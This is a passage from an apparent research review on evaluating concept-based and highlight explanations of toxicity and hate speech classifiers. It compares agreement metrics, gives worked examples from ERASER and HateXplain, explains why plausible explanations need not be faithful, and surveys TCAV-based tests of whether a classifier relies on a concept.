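A single alpha can also hide differences between concepts. Menzner and Leidner show that alpha with Hamming distance is, apart from a small-sample correction, a weighted average of a kappa-like coefficient for each concept. The weights are 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest for concepts cited about half the time. In the example, the model barely beats chance on "insult" (0.125) but does well on "threat" (0.67). The weights are 0.32 for "insult" and 0.18 for "threat", so the combined value is (0.32 × 0.125 + 0.18 × 0.67) / 0.50 = 0.32.

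### Scores and distributions

Researchers lose information when they reduce Concept Gradients or similar scores to a list. They can instead use a rank correlation, such as Kendall's tau, to compare the scores with the share of annotators who ticked each concept. To calculate tau, they count the pairs of concepts that the scores and the shares put in the same order, subtract the number of pairs put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties.

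The earlier scores for the comment about Amira rank the concepts, from highest to lowest, as "identity attack", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "sexually explicit". The annotators ticked "identity attack" and "insult" equally often and the others not at all. Of the ten pairs of concepts, four are tied in the annotators' ranking, five are in the same order in both rankings, and one ("insult" and "threat") is reversed. Tau is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 10) = 0.52. If the reversed pair were in the same order too, tau would be 0.77, because the annotators' ties rule out a perfect score. With so few concepts, researchers should average tau over many comments.

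Rank correlation ignores how much more popular one reason is than another. To keep this information, researchers can compare the distribution of annotators' reasons with the distribution of the model's. Muscato and colleagues do this for labels with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the formula works equally well for reasons:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *R*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *R*)

*P* and *Q* are the two distributions, *R* is their average, and the sums run over all concepts. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no concept has a nonzero probability in both.

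The three annotators made four ticks for the comment about Amira, two for "identity attack" and two for "insult". An explanation that gives equal weight to "identity attack" and "threat" has a divergence of 0.5 from the annotators' ticks. One that cites only "identity attack" has a divergence of 0.31, and one that gives equal weight to "identity attack" and "insult" has a divergence of 0.

The method has two practical problems. Muscato and colleagues warn that distributions are unstable when few people annotate each text, and three is very few. Concept Gradients can be negative, so researchers would have to convert them into shares first, and the results would depend on how they did so.

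### Baselines and the human ceiling

An agreement score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The simplest baseline ignores the comment and always cites the most common concept, which is "insult" in the example. Agreement between two annotators gives an estimate of the human ceiling. Suppose the reference answers come from one annotator, and a second annotator also ticks "insult" for 80 comments, 70 of which the first annotator ticked too.

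| Compared with the reference for "insult" | Raw agreement | F1 | Jaccard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 72% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.125 |
| Always "insult" | 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A second annotator | 80% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.375 |

A baseline that ignores the text scores higher than both the model and the second annotator on F1 and Jaccard. The model's kappa is only a third of the second annotator's, but its Jaccard overlap is 90% of the second annotator's, which makes the explanations seem almost as good as a person's reasons.

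Including "threat" doesn't solve the problem if researchers pool all the citations before calculating F1. The baseline then scores higher than the model (0.84 versus 0.81) because "insult" is much more common than "threat". If researchers instead calculate F1 for each concept and average the results, the model scores 0.76 and the baseline 0.44.

Another useful baseline pairs each comment with the explanation of a different, randomly chosen comment. This preserves overall patterns in the explanations, such as how many concepts the model cites and which ones it cites most often, but breaks their connection with the text. If real explanations score no higher than shuffled ones, the model has learned which reasons are common but not when they apply. This baseline works with any of the measures above.

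*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds a language model to the group of annotators and calculates alpha for the whole group to test whether the model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. This test becomes weaker as the number of annotators grows. Ten people and one model form 55 pairs, only ten of which include the model, so even a poor model may lower alpha only slightly. Comparing agreement in the model–human pairs with agreement in the human–human pairs would show the difference more clearly.

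The ceiling for agreement on reasons can be low. In Hong and colleagues' data, even when all four annotators had chosen the same label, two annotators' explanations fell into the same category only 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other.

### ERASER's measures for highlighted words

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares a toxicity model's cited concepts with reasons collected independently from annotators. Garg and colleagues have most of the data needed for this comparison in Civil Comments, but their F1 scores measure how well the concept model detects concepts, not whether Concept Gradients cites the concepts that annotators ticked. The closest precedent comes from work on highlighted words.

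*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of measures that hate speech researchers still use. It brought together seven datasets with human highlights, covering areas such as film reviews and fact-checking but not toxicity, and measured plausibility in three ways.

Token F1 compares individual words (or word-pieces) with the formula above. IOU F1 compares whole spans. It divides the number of words two spans share by the number of words in either, which is the Jaccard overlap again, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. Suppose an annotator highlights "People from her country" and a method marks "her country". The overlap is exactly 0.5, so the span doesn't count as a match, even though token F1 is 0.67. If the method also marks "from", the overlap rises to 0.75 and the span counts as a full match.

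AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is for methods that score every word. It summarises precision and recall at all thresholds, so researchers don't have to choose one.

DeYoung and colleagues included a baseline that gave words random scores. On CoS-E, a dataset of short common-sense questions, this baseline had an AUPRC of 0.594, so a score of about 0.6 there is no better than random guessing. LIME, a method that removes words from a text and measures how the output changes, scored 0.544. The model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes at one stage of the calculation, scored 0.606.

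On CoS-E, human highlights had an F1 of 0.654 with one another, compared with 0.519 for the best model. For some other datasets, each annotator was compared with a majority that included the annotator's own highlights, which overstates human agreement.

ERASER has two further measures, for faithfulness. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability the model gives its predicted label for text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words:

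Comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

Sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

If the model relied on the highlighted words, removing them should lower the probability a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only them should lower it very little (low sufficiency). Neither measure uses human highlights.

### HateXplain

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) applied these measures to hate speech in *HateXplain*. They used lists of offensive words to collect 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation. In a pilot, 621 crowdworkers labelled 20 posts each, and 253 of them went on to the main task. Three annotators labelled each post, and the majority decided its label. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.46. Mathew and colleagues left out the 919 posts for which all three annotators chose different labels.

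In HateXplain, if the majority label was hate speech or offensive, two or three people highlighted words that could justify it. They marked about 5.5 words per post on average. The highlighters weren't always the people who had labelled the post, and they had to justify the final label even if they had chosen another. The highlights are therefore often reasons for someone else's judgement. This may help explain why Muhumuza and colleagues found that annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words.

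The labels are open to doubt. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a classifier on 1,922 of the posts, and the classifier disagreed with the dataset's labels on 597. Two researchers reviewed these cases and considered 335 problematic, for example because a post labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only the classifier's apparent errors, so we don't know how common such problems are in the rest of the data.

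Mathew and colleagues tested several classifiers, some of which they also trained to pay attention to the words people had highlighted. They used the five highest-scoring words as the explanation for the faithfulness measures. Four of the ten combinations of classifier and explanation method show how much the rankings differ:

| Classifier and explanation method | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
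|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network trained with highlights, attention | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT trained with highlights, LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| CNN-GRU (another neural network), LIME | 0.627 | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.648 | 0.316 | −0.082 |

The recurrent network has the best score on all three plausibility measures, but the second-lowest comprehensiveness of the ten combinations. BERT trained with highlights and explained by LIME is the most accurate and has the highest comprehensiveness, but the lowest IOU F1. CNN-GRU has the best sufficiency score, which is negative because the model gave its predicted label a higher probability from five words than from the whole post.

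The recurrent network leads in plausibility partly because Mathew and colleagues trained its attention to match human highlights and then scored that attention against highlights of the same kind. The published scores don't include a baseline that only marks known slurs. Such a baseline might also have done well, since three words, all common in the highlights for hate speech, appear in 30% of the hateful posts.

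These results are from 2020, and newer methods match the highlights much better. Muscato and colleagues retrained several systems in 2026 and reported IOU F1 scores of up to 0.557 on HateXplain, compared with 0.120 for Mathew and colleagues' BERT trained with highlights and explained by attention. The 0.557 came from a version trained on randomly sampled words instead of the majority's highlights, which is a reason for caution about small differences on this measure.

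Even the plausibility measures can rank systems differently. One system in the same comparison had an IOU F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745, while a variant of it had 0.498 and 0.435, respectively. The first system also had the highest comprehensiveness of the HateXplain systems, 0.479, despite its poor IOU F1. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which covers hate speech in several languages, still uses token F1, IOU F1, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

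*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also reports that different explanation methods scored best on plausibility and faithfulness. On HateXplain, attention matched human highlights best, with a token F1 of 0.60 and an average overlap of 0.38. Removing the words highlighted by integrated gradients caused the largest prediction drop, up to 0.74. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports the same two figures for attention, so the papers probably describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

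## Why agreement with annotators does not show that the model used a concept

An explanation can match annotators' reasons without describing what the classifier relied on, because the match may come from the text alone. If a comment contains an insult, an annotator will probably tick "insult", and a concept model will probably give "insult" a high score. The insult causes both, whether or not the toxicity classifier relies on insults.

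### A classifier that responds to identity terms

Suppose researchers have 200 comments, of which 100 contain an insult. An identity term, such as "Muslim", occurs in 90 of the insulting comments and in 10 of the others. Annotators label all the insulting comments, and no others, as toxic and tick "insult" as the reason. The classifier flags a comment exactly when it contains the identity term.

| Comment contains | Number | Annotators | Classifier | Classifier, without the insult | Classifier, without the identity term |
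|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult and identity term | 90 | toxic ("insult") | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| Identity term only | 10 | harmless | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| Insult only | 10 | toxic ("insult") | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| Neither | 90 | harmless | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |

The classifier and the annotators give the same label to 180 of the 200 comments. This 90% accuracy does not show whether the classifier used a given concept to choose its labels.

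Suppose an explanation cites "insult" whenever a comment contains one. Among the 100 flagged comments, the explanation and the annotators both cite "insult" for 90 and both leave it out for 10. They agree on all 100, so Cohen's kappa is 1. But removing the insults would change none of the model's predictions, while removing the identity terms would change its predictions for all 100 flagged comments.

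A better agreement statistic wouldn't help, because the match isn't due to chance. This explanation would match the annotators perfectly whether the classifier relied on insults or on identity terms, so the match gives researchers no reason to favour either possibility.

Concept activation vectors and Concept Gradients can fail in the same way, although agreement could be stronger evidence with these methods because their scores do depend on the toxicity classifier. A classifier that ignores insults may not represent them separately from identity terms. A linear probe trained to detect insults from its activations might then do best by detecting identity terms, which would classify 180 of the 200 comments correctly. Researchers would call the resulting vector "insult", although it pointed towards identity terms. The toxicity score would rise in that direction, so the explanation could cite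 "insult" for all 100 flagged comments, and the annotators would have ticked it for 90 of them.

### Faithful explanations of biased classifiers

The explanation "contains an identity term" would be right about the classifier for all 100 flagged comments. But the annotators never give this reason, so its Jaccard overlap with their reasons would be 0 for every comment. Researchers who chose between the two explanations by agreement with annotators would discard the one that reveals the fault.

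Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrate this problem with images of handwritten digits. Their classifier is simple enough to explain exactly. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest total. To measure plausibility, they checked whether the pixel that contributed most was inside a box around the digit, and it always was. They then changed the weights so that the top left corner of the image contributed most. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the plausibility score fell from 100% to 0%, even though the explanation was still exact.

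These numbers make the demonstration look a little more decisive than it is. The corner pixel adds the same amount to every digit's total, so it never affects which digit the classifier chooses. An explanation of why the classifier chose 7 over 1 could reasonably leave the pixel out. In the toxicity example, however, the identity term determines every label.

Wang and Wang conclude that when a faithful explanation conflicts with human expectations, researchers should blame the model, not the explanation. This requires knowing that the explanation is faithful, because a random list of concepts would also conflict with annotators' reasons. Once researchers have established faithfulness by other means, they can use agreement to measure whether the classifier relies on reasons that people accept.

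### Why people can't judge faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one.

Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario". An odd explanation might have made the judge suspicious. Someone who reviews appeals against automated removals is in a similar position, though usually with less at stake.

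Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a model's explanations just because the model was designed to be interpretable. Researchers once considered attention weights inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. The same caution applies to concept bottleneck models, whose concept scores may not depend on the concepts they are named after.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests of faithfulness rely on one of three assumptions:

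- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions about similar inputs reasons about them similarly.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

A classifier that flagged only insults would give 180 of the 200 comments the same labels as the identity-term classifier. Researchers who tested the two classifiers only on those 180 comments might wrongly conclude that both worked the same way.

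It's also much easier to refute faithfulness with these assumptions than to prove it, since one counterexample is enough and a proof would have to cover a vast number of texts. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep producing counterexamples. They suggest estimating how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. For instance, a method might be reliable for comments that contain open insults but not for comments that mention a religion.

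### Acceptable reasons that hide the real one

Training a model on human reasons can lead it to produce explanations that don't show what it relies on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how this could happen in a classifier with two parts. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor assigns a label using only those words. Researchers often call such highlights faithful because the predictor receives no other words.

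The example is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the word "Iran" strongly predicts a negative review in the training data, and developers have trained the selector to imitate human highlights. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the selector could respond to "Iran" but highlight "disappointed", and the predictor would return "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, although neither word was in the highlight.

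If the "insult" score in a concept bottleneck model for toxicity rose whenever a comment contained "Muslim", the score would be responding to the word rather than to insults. Annotators would still find "insult" an acceptable reason for most of the flagged comments.

The review is made up, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether real highlights carry information that readers wouldn't expect. They trained another classifier to predict a system's label from the positions of the highlighted words, not the words themselves. For sentences from film reviews, which had two possible labels, it was right 52% to 63% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% for guessing. For news articles on four topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the systems used the positions to choose labels. Important words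 may occur in different places in different kinds of article.

Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Whoever gives an explanation may want to persuade, but the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. They argue that if the model is wrong, an explanation built to persuade turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie. A model can cause this harm without any intention to deceive if its training rewards highlights that people find acceptable.

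They propose instead that explanations be faithful and also work the way readers assume. Readers who see "insult" next to a toxic label assume that an insult in the comment led to the label. If the score called "insult" responds to identity terms, readers will misunderstand the classifier even though the label depended on that score.

### Concept models trained on annotators' ticks

Agreement can also be circular. Garg and colleagues trained their concept model to predict which concepts the Civil Comments annotators had ticked. If researchers compared the resulting explanations with ticks from the same dataset, some of the agreement would result directly from this training.

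Suppose an explanation cites "insult" when the concept model's score is above 0.5 and the Concept Gradient is positive. If the gradient for "insult" is positive for every flagged comment, the concept model's score alone determines which of them get "insult" as a reason. Researchers could then replace the toxicity classifier with any other that has positive gradients for these comments, and agreement with annotators on them would not change.

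Testing the concept model on new comments prevents it from benefiting from memorised answers, and comparing it with new annotators shows whether it has learned more than one group's habits. Both checks are worthwhile, but neither shows whether the toxicity classifier uses the concept.

The Civil Comments annotators used the same form to label comments for toxicity and to tick concepts such as "insult". If some of them ticked "insult" for any comment they disliked, a classifier trained on the labels and a concept model trained on the ticks could both learn to recognise comments that people dislike. The "insult" score would then rise and fall with the toxicity score and match the annotators' ticks, even if neither model had learned what an insult is.

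Researchers can check how much of the agreement is circular by leaving out the toxicity classifier and listing every concept that the concept model detects. If these lists match annotators' reasons as well as the full explanations do, the classifier adds nothing to the agreement.

### Training explanations to match people's expectations

Some developers make agreement with people a goal of training. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a classifier that learns 20 concepts without concept labels. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate a concept and describes what they have in common. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses this description to highlight matching words in other texts. Training then reduces the difference between these highlights and the words that activate the concept, with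 more weight on important concepts. If GPT-4o identifies no meaning in a concept, training pushes its activation towards zero.

Sun and colleagues tested ECO-Concept on reviews, news, tweets and scientific citations, but not on toxicity labels. People found its concepts easier to understand. Asked which of four examples didn't belong with the others, participants chose correctly 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, and did worse with each of the three other methods. Explanations also helped participants predict the classifier's output for beer reviews, raising their accuracy from 80.8% to 98.3%. However, participants saw explanations of the same output they had to predict, so the explanations may have revealed the answer.

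ECO-Concept's training changes the classifier as well as its explanations. Since the label depends only on the concept scores, the classifier may use more understandable concepts as a result, but the method can't guarantee this. ECO-Concept uses RoBERTa, which represents each word in context, so its representation of "idiot" can contain information about an identity term elsewhere in the comment. A concept could focus on "idiot", match GPT-4o-mini's highlights, and still have a score that depends on the identity term.

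*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* applies a similar idea to hate speech, with annotators' highlights as the target. The training minimises

*L* = *L*cls + λ × (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

Here *L*cls is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and *n* is the number of words. The importance score *s*ᵢ comes from an explanation method and runs from 0 to 1, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if annotators highlighted word *i* and 0 if they didn't. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much the match matters.

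Suppose annotators highlighted only the last of four words, and the importance scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. The average squared difference is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.3125. The researchers set λ to 5 for HateXplain, so this mismatch would add about 1.56 to the total. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.8, *L*cls would be about 0.22. Training could therefore reduce the total much more by changing the importance scores than by improving the prediction.

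The preprint concludes that this training makes explanations more plausible. But it reports agreement scores and the prediction drop, its measure of faithfulness, only for models trained this way. Without figures for the ordinary model, we can't tell whether either improved. It also reports agreement with human highlights for BullySent, a bullying dataset that, by its own description, has none.

Language models raise the same concern on a larger scale. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that the way these models are trained favours plausible explanations. Developers train them on human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers, and raters reward explanations that seem coherent. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this conflicts with faithfulness, but they don't measure the conflict in this position paper.

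Their example is a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model's explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, and a doctor accepts the prediction because these sound medically relevant, but the model actually relied on the day of the week of the appointment. Similarly, a toxicity label with "insult" as its stated reason could reassure a moderator even though the classifier had responded to an identity term.

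One solution that Agarwal and colleagues propose is to train language models on carefully chosen examples of correct reasoning, so that the models reproduce these patterns in their explanations. This could make the problem worse, because a model might learn to write the correct reasoning for a medical prediction and still make the prediction from the day of the week.

### Leaving out wrong predictions

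Researchers often compare reasons only where the classifier and the annotators agree on the label. In the identity-term example, this excludes the ten harmless comments that the classifier flagged. Those ten contain no insult, so the explanation cites no concept for them, and they are the only flagged comments it obviously fails to explain. The remaining 90 flagged comments all contain an insult, so "insult" looks like a complete explanation.

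The ten insulting comments that the classifier missed are just as informative. If insults caused the classifier to label comments toxic, it should have labelled these toxic too. A study that includes only flagged comments would leave them out.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should be able to explain incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones. They say that tests that depend on the correct label bring in people's ideas of what the model should do, and so measure plausibility. The LACOAT study, for instance, would have made the method's summaries look much better if it had covered only correct labels.

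### What plausible explanations are good for

For some purposes, a plausible explanation is enough. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model what 5! is. The student needs to see that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model produced the answer from memory. Similarly, new moderators have to learn why a comment counts as an identity attack, and an explanation that agrees with experienced annotators can teach them this regardless of how the classifier reached its label.

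Plausible explanations can also help users contest decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a user might object that the model ignored something important, or that the highlighted words don't support the outcome. Both objections require an explanation that the user can understand. The concept "identity attack" gives the person who wrote the comment about Amira a claim to dispute, which a list of activations would not.

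But if the author only wants to rewrite the comment so that the classifier no longer flags it, giving her a reason the classifier didn't use can waste her time. She might remove the stereotype about Amira's country and find that the classifier still flags the comment because of the name "Amira".

If annotators highlight insults and not identity terms, training a classifier on their highlights could also make it less likely to flag harmless comments that mention an identity. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* reports some evidence of this for HateXplain posts that mention an identity group. The ordinary model flagged 33.4% of the harmless posts among them, compared with 26.9% for the model whose attention had been trained to match the highlights. The rate fell from 44.1% to 32.4% for posts that mentioned Muslims, but rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%,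 for posts in the "African" category.

On the 1,129 posts that mention no identity group, the two models have the same accuracy, F1 and error rates to three decimal places. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match this closely, so the table may contain an error and these figures need checking.

### Whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful

If plausible explanations were usually faithful, researchers could use agreement as a rough substitute for harder tests. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found some support for this in two tasks that don't involve toxicity. In one, a language model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other, whether a statement goes against common sense. They tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2 on 100 examples per task, and each model wrote an explanation after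 giving its answer.

Yeo and colleagues measured faithfulness with activation patching. They replaced important words in a text so that a different answer would be correct, then ran the model on the new text while restoring activations from the original text, one at a time. If restoring an activation made the original output more likely again, the output depended on that activation. They did this separately for the answer and the explanation, and treated an explanation as more faithful the more closely the two patterns of dependence matched. GPT-4o, not people, rated how plausible the explanations were.

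Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated in both tasks, but Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small. The correlation also seems to come from comparing the six models with one another. More capable models may simply do better on both measures. If so, the more plausible of two explanations from the same model isn't necessarily more faithful.

Their measure can also miss an unfaithful explanation. Suppose an identity term causes a language model both to label a comment toxic and to write that the comment contains an insult. The label and the explanation would depend on the same activations, so the explanation would count as faithful even though it gave a false reason for the label.

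Agreement and faithfulness may be positively related for hate speech too. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* tested four explanation methods on HateXplain. LIME had both the lowest agreement with human highlights and the smallest prediction drop, whether the methods highlighted a fixed number of words or every word above a threshold. However, different methods scored highest on the two measures. Results from only four methods are weak evidence, but they suggest that an explanation can do badly on both measures, so agreement and faithfulness aren't simply opposites.

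### Alignment without better decisions

Plausible explanations might still be worth having if they helped people make better decisions. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) tested this with concept bottleneck models for images. In one study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right about seven of them. In the other, 104 people played Blackjack while a model suggested moves. Some players saw the concepts behind each suggestion, such as the total value of their cards, and others saw only the suggestion.

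The concept models increased human–machine alignment, meaning how often participants chose the same diagnosis or move as the model, but did not significantly improve accuracy. Following a model more often only helps if the model tends to be right where the person would have been wrong. A doctor who would diagnose seven of the ten images correctly on her own could agree with the model about every image and still get only seven right.

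Many participants could also change the model's concept scores and see whether its suggestion changed. Furby and colleagues found that this often increased participants' trust in the model, but that the trust was sometimes misplaced.

The study concerns shared decisions, not shared reasons, so it doesn't show what would happen if a toxicity model's explanations contained the same concepts as a moderator's. It may also have been too small to detect a modest gain, because its 104 Blackjack players were split into eight groups.

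Even a clear gain in accuracy wouldn't have shown that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its label is right and random punctuation marks when its label is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust labels that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't show how the system chose its labels.

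## Testing whether the classifier depends on the concept

To find out whether a classifier uses a concept, researchers have to change something and see whether the label changes. They can edit the text, alter the classifier's internal representation of it, or retrain the classifier on different data.

### Necessity and sufficiency

*Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a label can depend on a concept. A concept is **sufficient** for a label if every text that contains the concept gets the label. It is **necessary** if every text that gets the label contains the concept. We can also apply these terms to a single comment. An insult is necessary for a comment's toxic label if the comment would lose the label without it, and sufficient if the comment would keep the label whatever else it said.

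A good reason for a label doesn't have to be necessary or sufficient for it. Insults aren't necessary, because a threat can be toxic without one. Words for negative emotions aren't sufficient, because people also use them to describe injustice, as in Nejadgholi and colleagues' example, "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed."

Counting how often a concept and a label occur together isn't enough to test for dependence. The earlier classifier that responded only to identity terms flagged 90 of the 100 comments with insults, and 90 of the 100 comments it flagged contained insults. Insults would therefore seem almost sufficient and almost necessary for a flag, even though the classifier ignored them.

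Before testing for dependence, researchers can check whether the concept is easy enough to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations of image classifiers sometimes cite concepts that are harder to learn than the label. One explanation of "bathroom" cited toilets, showers and bathtubs, all harder to learn than bathrooms. A classifier is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by features it recognises less well. The same doubt applies to "threat" in the study by Garg and colleagues. Their models had a much lower F1 for threats than for toxicity, but threats are also rarer, which tends to lower F1.

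### Over-reliance on negative emotion

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether negative emotion alone is enough for three classifiers to label a text as abusive. All three are versions of RoBERTa, and the researchers call them Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval after their training data.

The 280 test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of short examples for testing hate speech classifiers. Half describe a protected group in very negative terms, such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting." The other half are objections to such descriptions, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." A classifier that flags both halves is responding to the negative description regardless of context.

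To avoid depending on one threshold, the researchers calculated accuracy at every threshold from 0 to 1 and took the area under the resulting curve. Their measure of false sufficiency is 1 minus this area. Because the two halves are equally large, it simplifies to

False sufficiency = ½ − ½(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

where *m*₁ is the average score of the hateful sentences and *m*₂ is the average score of the others. TweetEval's result of 0.50 therefore means that it gave both halves the same average score. Civil Comments (0.41) and Jigsaw (0.40) scored the hateful sentences only 0.18 and 0.20 higher on average.

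This measure alone can't identify over-reliance. A classifier that gave every sentence a score of 0.05 would also get 0.50, although it would flag nothing. The full score distributions rule this out here, since all three classifiers flagged most sentences in both halves over a wide range of thresholds.

Nejadgholi and colleagues then tried to reach the same conclusion without labelled test sentences. They made concept activation vectors from sentences such as "Muslims are [emotion word]" and calculated two scores on 2,000 tweets. The usual TCAV score only counts positive derivatives. The second score, which they call magnitude, adds up these derivatives and divides by the number of tweets, so it also reflects their size.

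| | Jigsaw | Civil Comments | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sufficiency | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| TCAV score | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| TCAV score, random concepts | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Magnitude | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Magnitude, random concepts | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Concepts need to be compared with random ones because, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) warned when they introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, even randomly chosen examples produce a concept vector. Random concepts had an average TCAV score of 0.7 on Jigsaw and TweetEval, so a score of 0.7 on either dataset would be little evidence that the classifier depends on a concept.

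TweetEval has the highest false sufficiency and by far the highest magnitude, so the two approaches agree on the worst classifier. They are less informative about the other two. For Jigsaw, only the TCAV score differs significantly from that of random concepts, and for Civil Comments, only the magnitude does.

In another test with groups such as doctors and Canadians, Civil Comments and TweetEval had almost the same false sufficiency for anger (0.35 and 0.36), but their magnitudes were 0.02 and 0.17. A difference in magnitude between two classifiers may partly reflect the scale of their activations. If two classifiers produced identical scores but one had activations half as large, that classifier's derivatives would be twice as large.

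Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using their scores only to compare classifiers, not as proof that a classifier has no flaws. Their test sentences are also much simpler than real comments.

### Negative sentiment and identity terms

The same four researchers had already studied sentiment in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, using a single classifier trained on Civil Comments. They wrote sentences of the form "They are [adjective]", with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment. They calculated TCAV scores for each level. They also added the sentences to random tweets and measured how much the probability of a toxic label rose.

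| Adjectives | TCAV score | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.01 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 |
| Very negative and very positive, mixed | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The classifier responds to negative adjectives. It gave "I saw these people" a toxicity probability of 0.01, which rose to 0.56 with "They are terrible" but stayed at 0.01 with "They are wonderful".

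In the last row, the mixed adjectives raised the probability almost as much as the negative ones, but their TCAV score was close to zero. The rise of 0.11 is about the average of the separate results for very negative and very positive adjectives. TCAV instead averages the sentences' representations into one direction, and a direction halfway between "terrible" and "wonderful" doesn't correspond to any concept the classifier responds to. The study concludes that the TCAV score, unlike the rise in probability, can be used to distinguish a coherent concept from an incoherent one.

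The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of seven identity groups. With "women", the classifier responded much more to negative adjectives than to positive ones, as it should. With "gay people", "Black people" and "Muslims", TCAV scores stayed high even for very positive adjectives. With "disabled people", the classifier didn't respond even to very negative ones. An average over all comments would hide these differences, so researchers should also test dependence separately for comments about each group.

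This happened even though the classifier's developers had trained it to avoid bias against identity terms in harmless comments. But the study covers only one classifier and one type of sentence. It also doesn't separate negative sentiment from insults, since "They are terrible" is both when it refers to people. Because the researchers added sentiment to texts but never removed it, their experiment tests sufficiency more than necessity.

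### Removing a concept from the representation

To test whether the concept was necessary for the label, Yu and colleagues took a text's final representation, subtracted the average of the cluster LACOAT had matched to it, and ran the classifier on the result.

| Task (RoBERTa) | Labels changed by removing the concept | Labels changed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 46.44% | 0.13% |
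| Sentiment of film reviews | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 8.83% | 0.55% |

Removing the clusters lowered accuracy on toxicity from 91.55% to 51.78%. Yu and colleagues conclude that these clusters are crucial to the classifier's decisions. They suspect that the effect was smaller in the third task because the relevant information is spread over several concepts.

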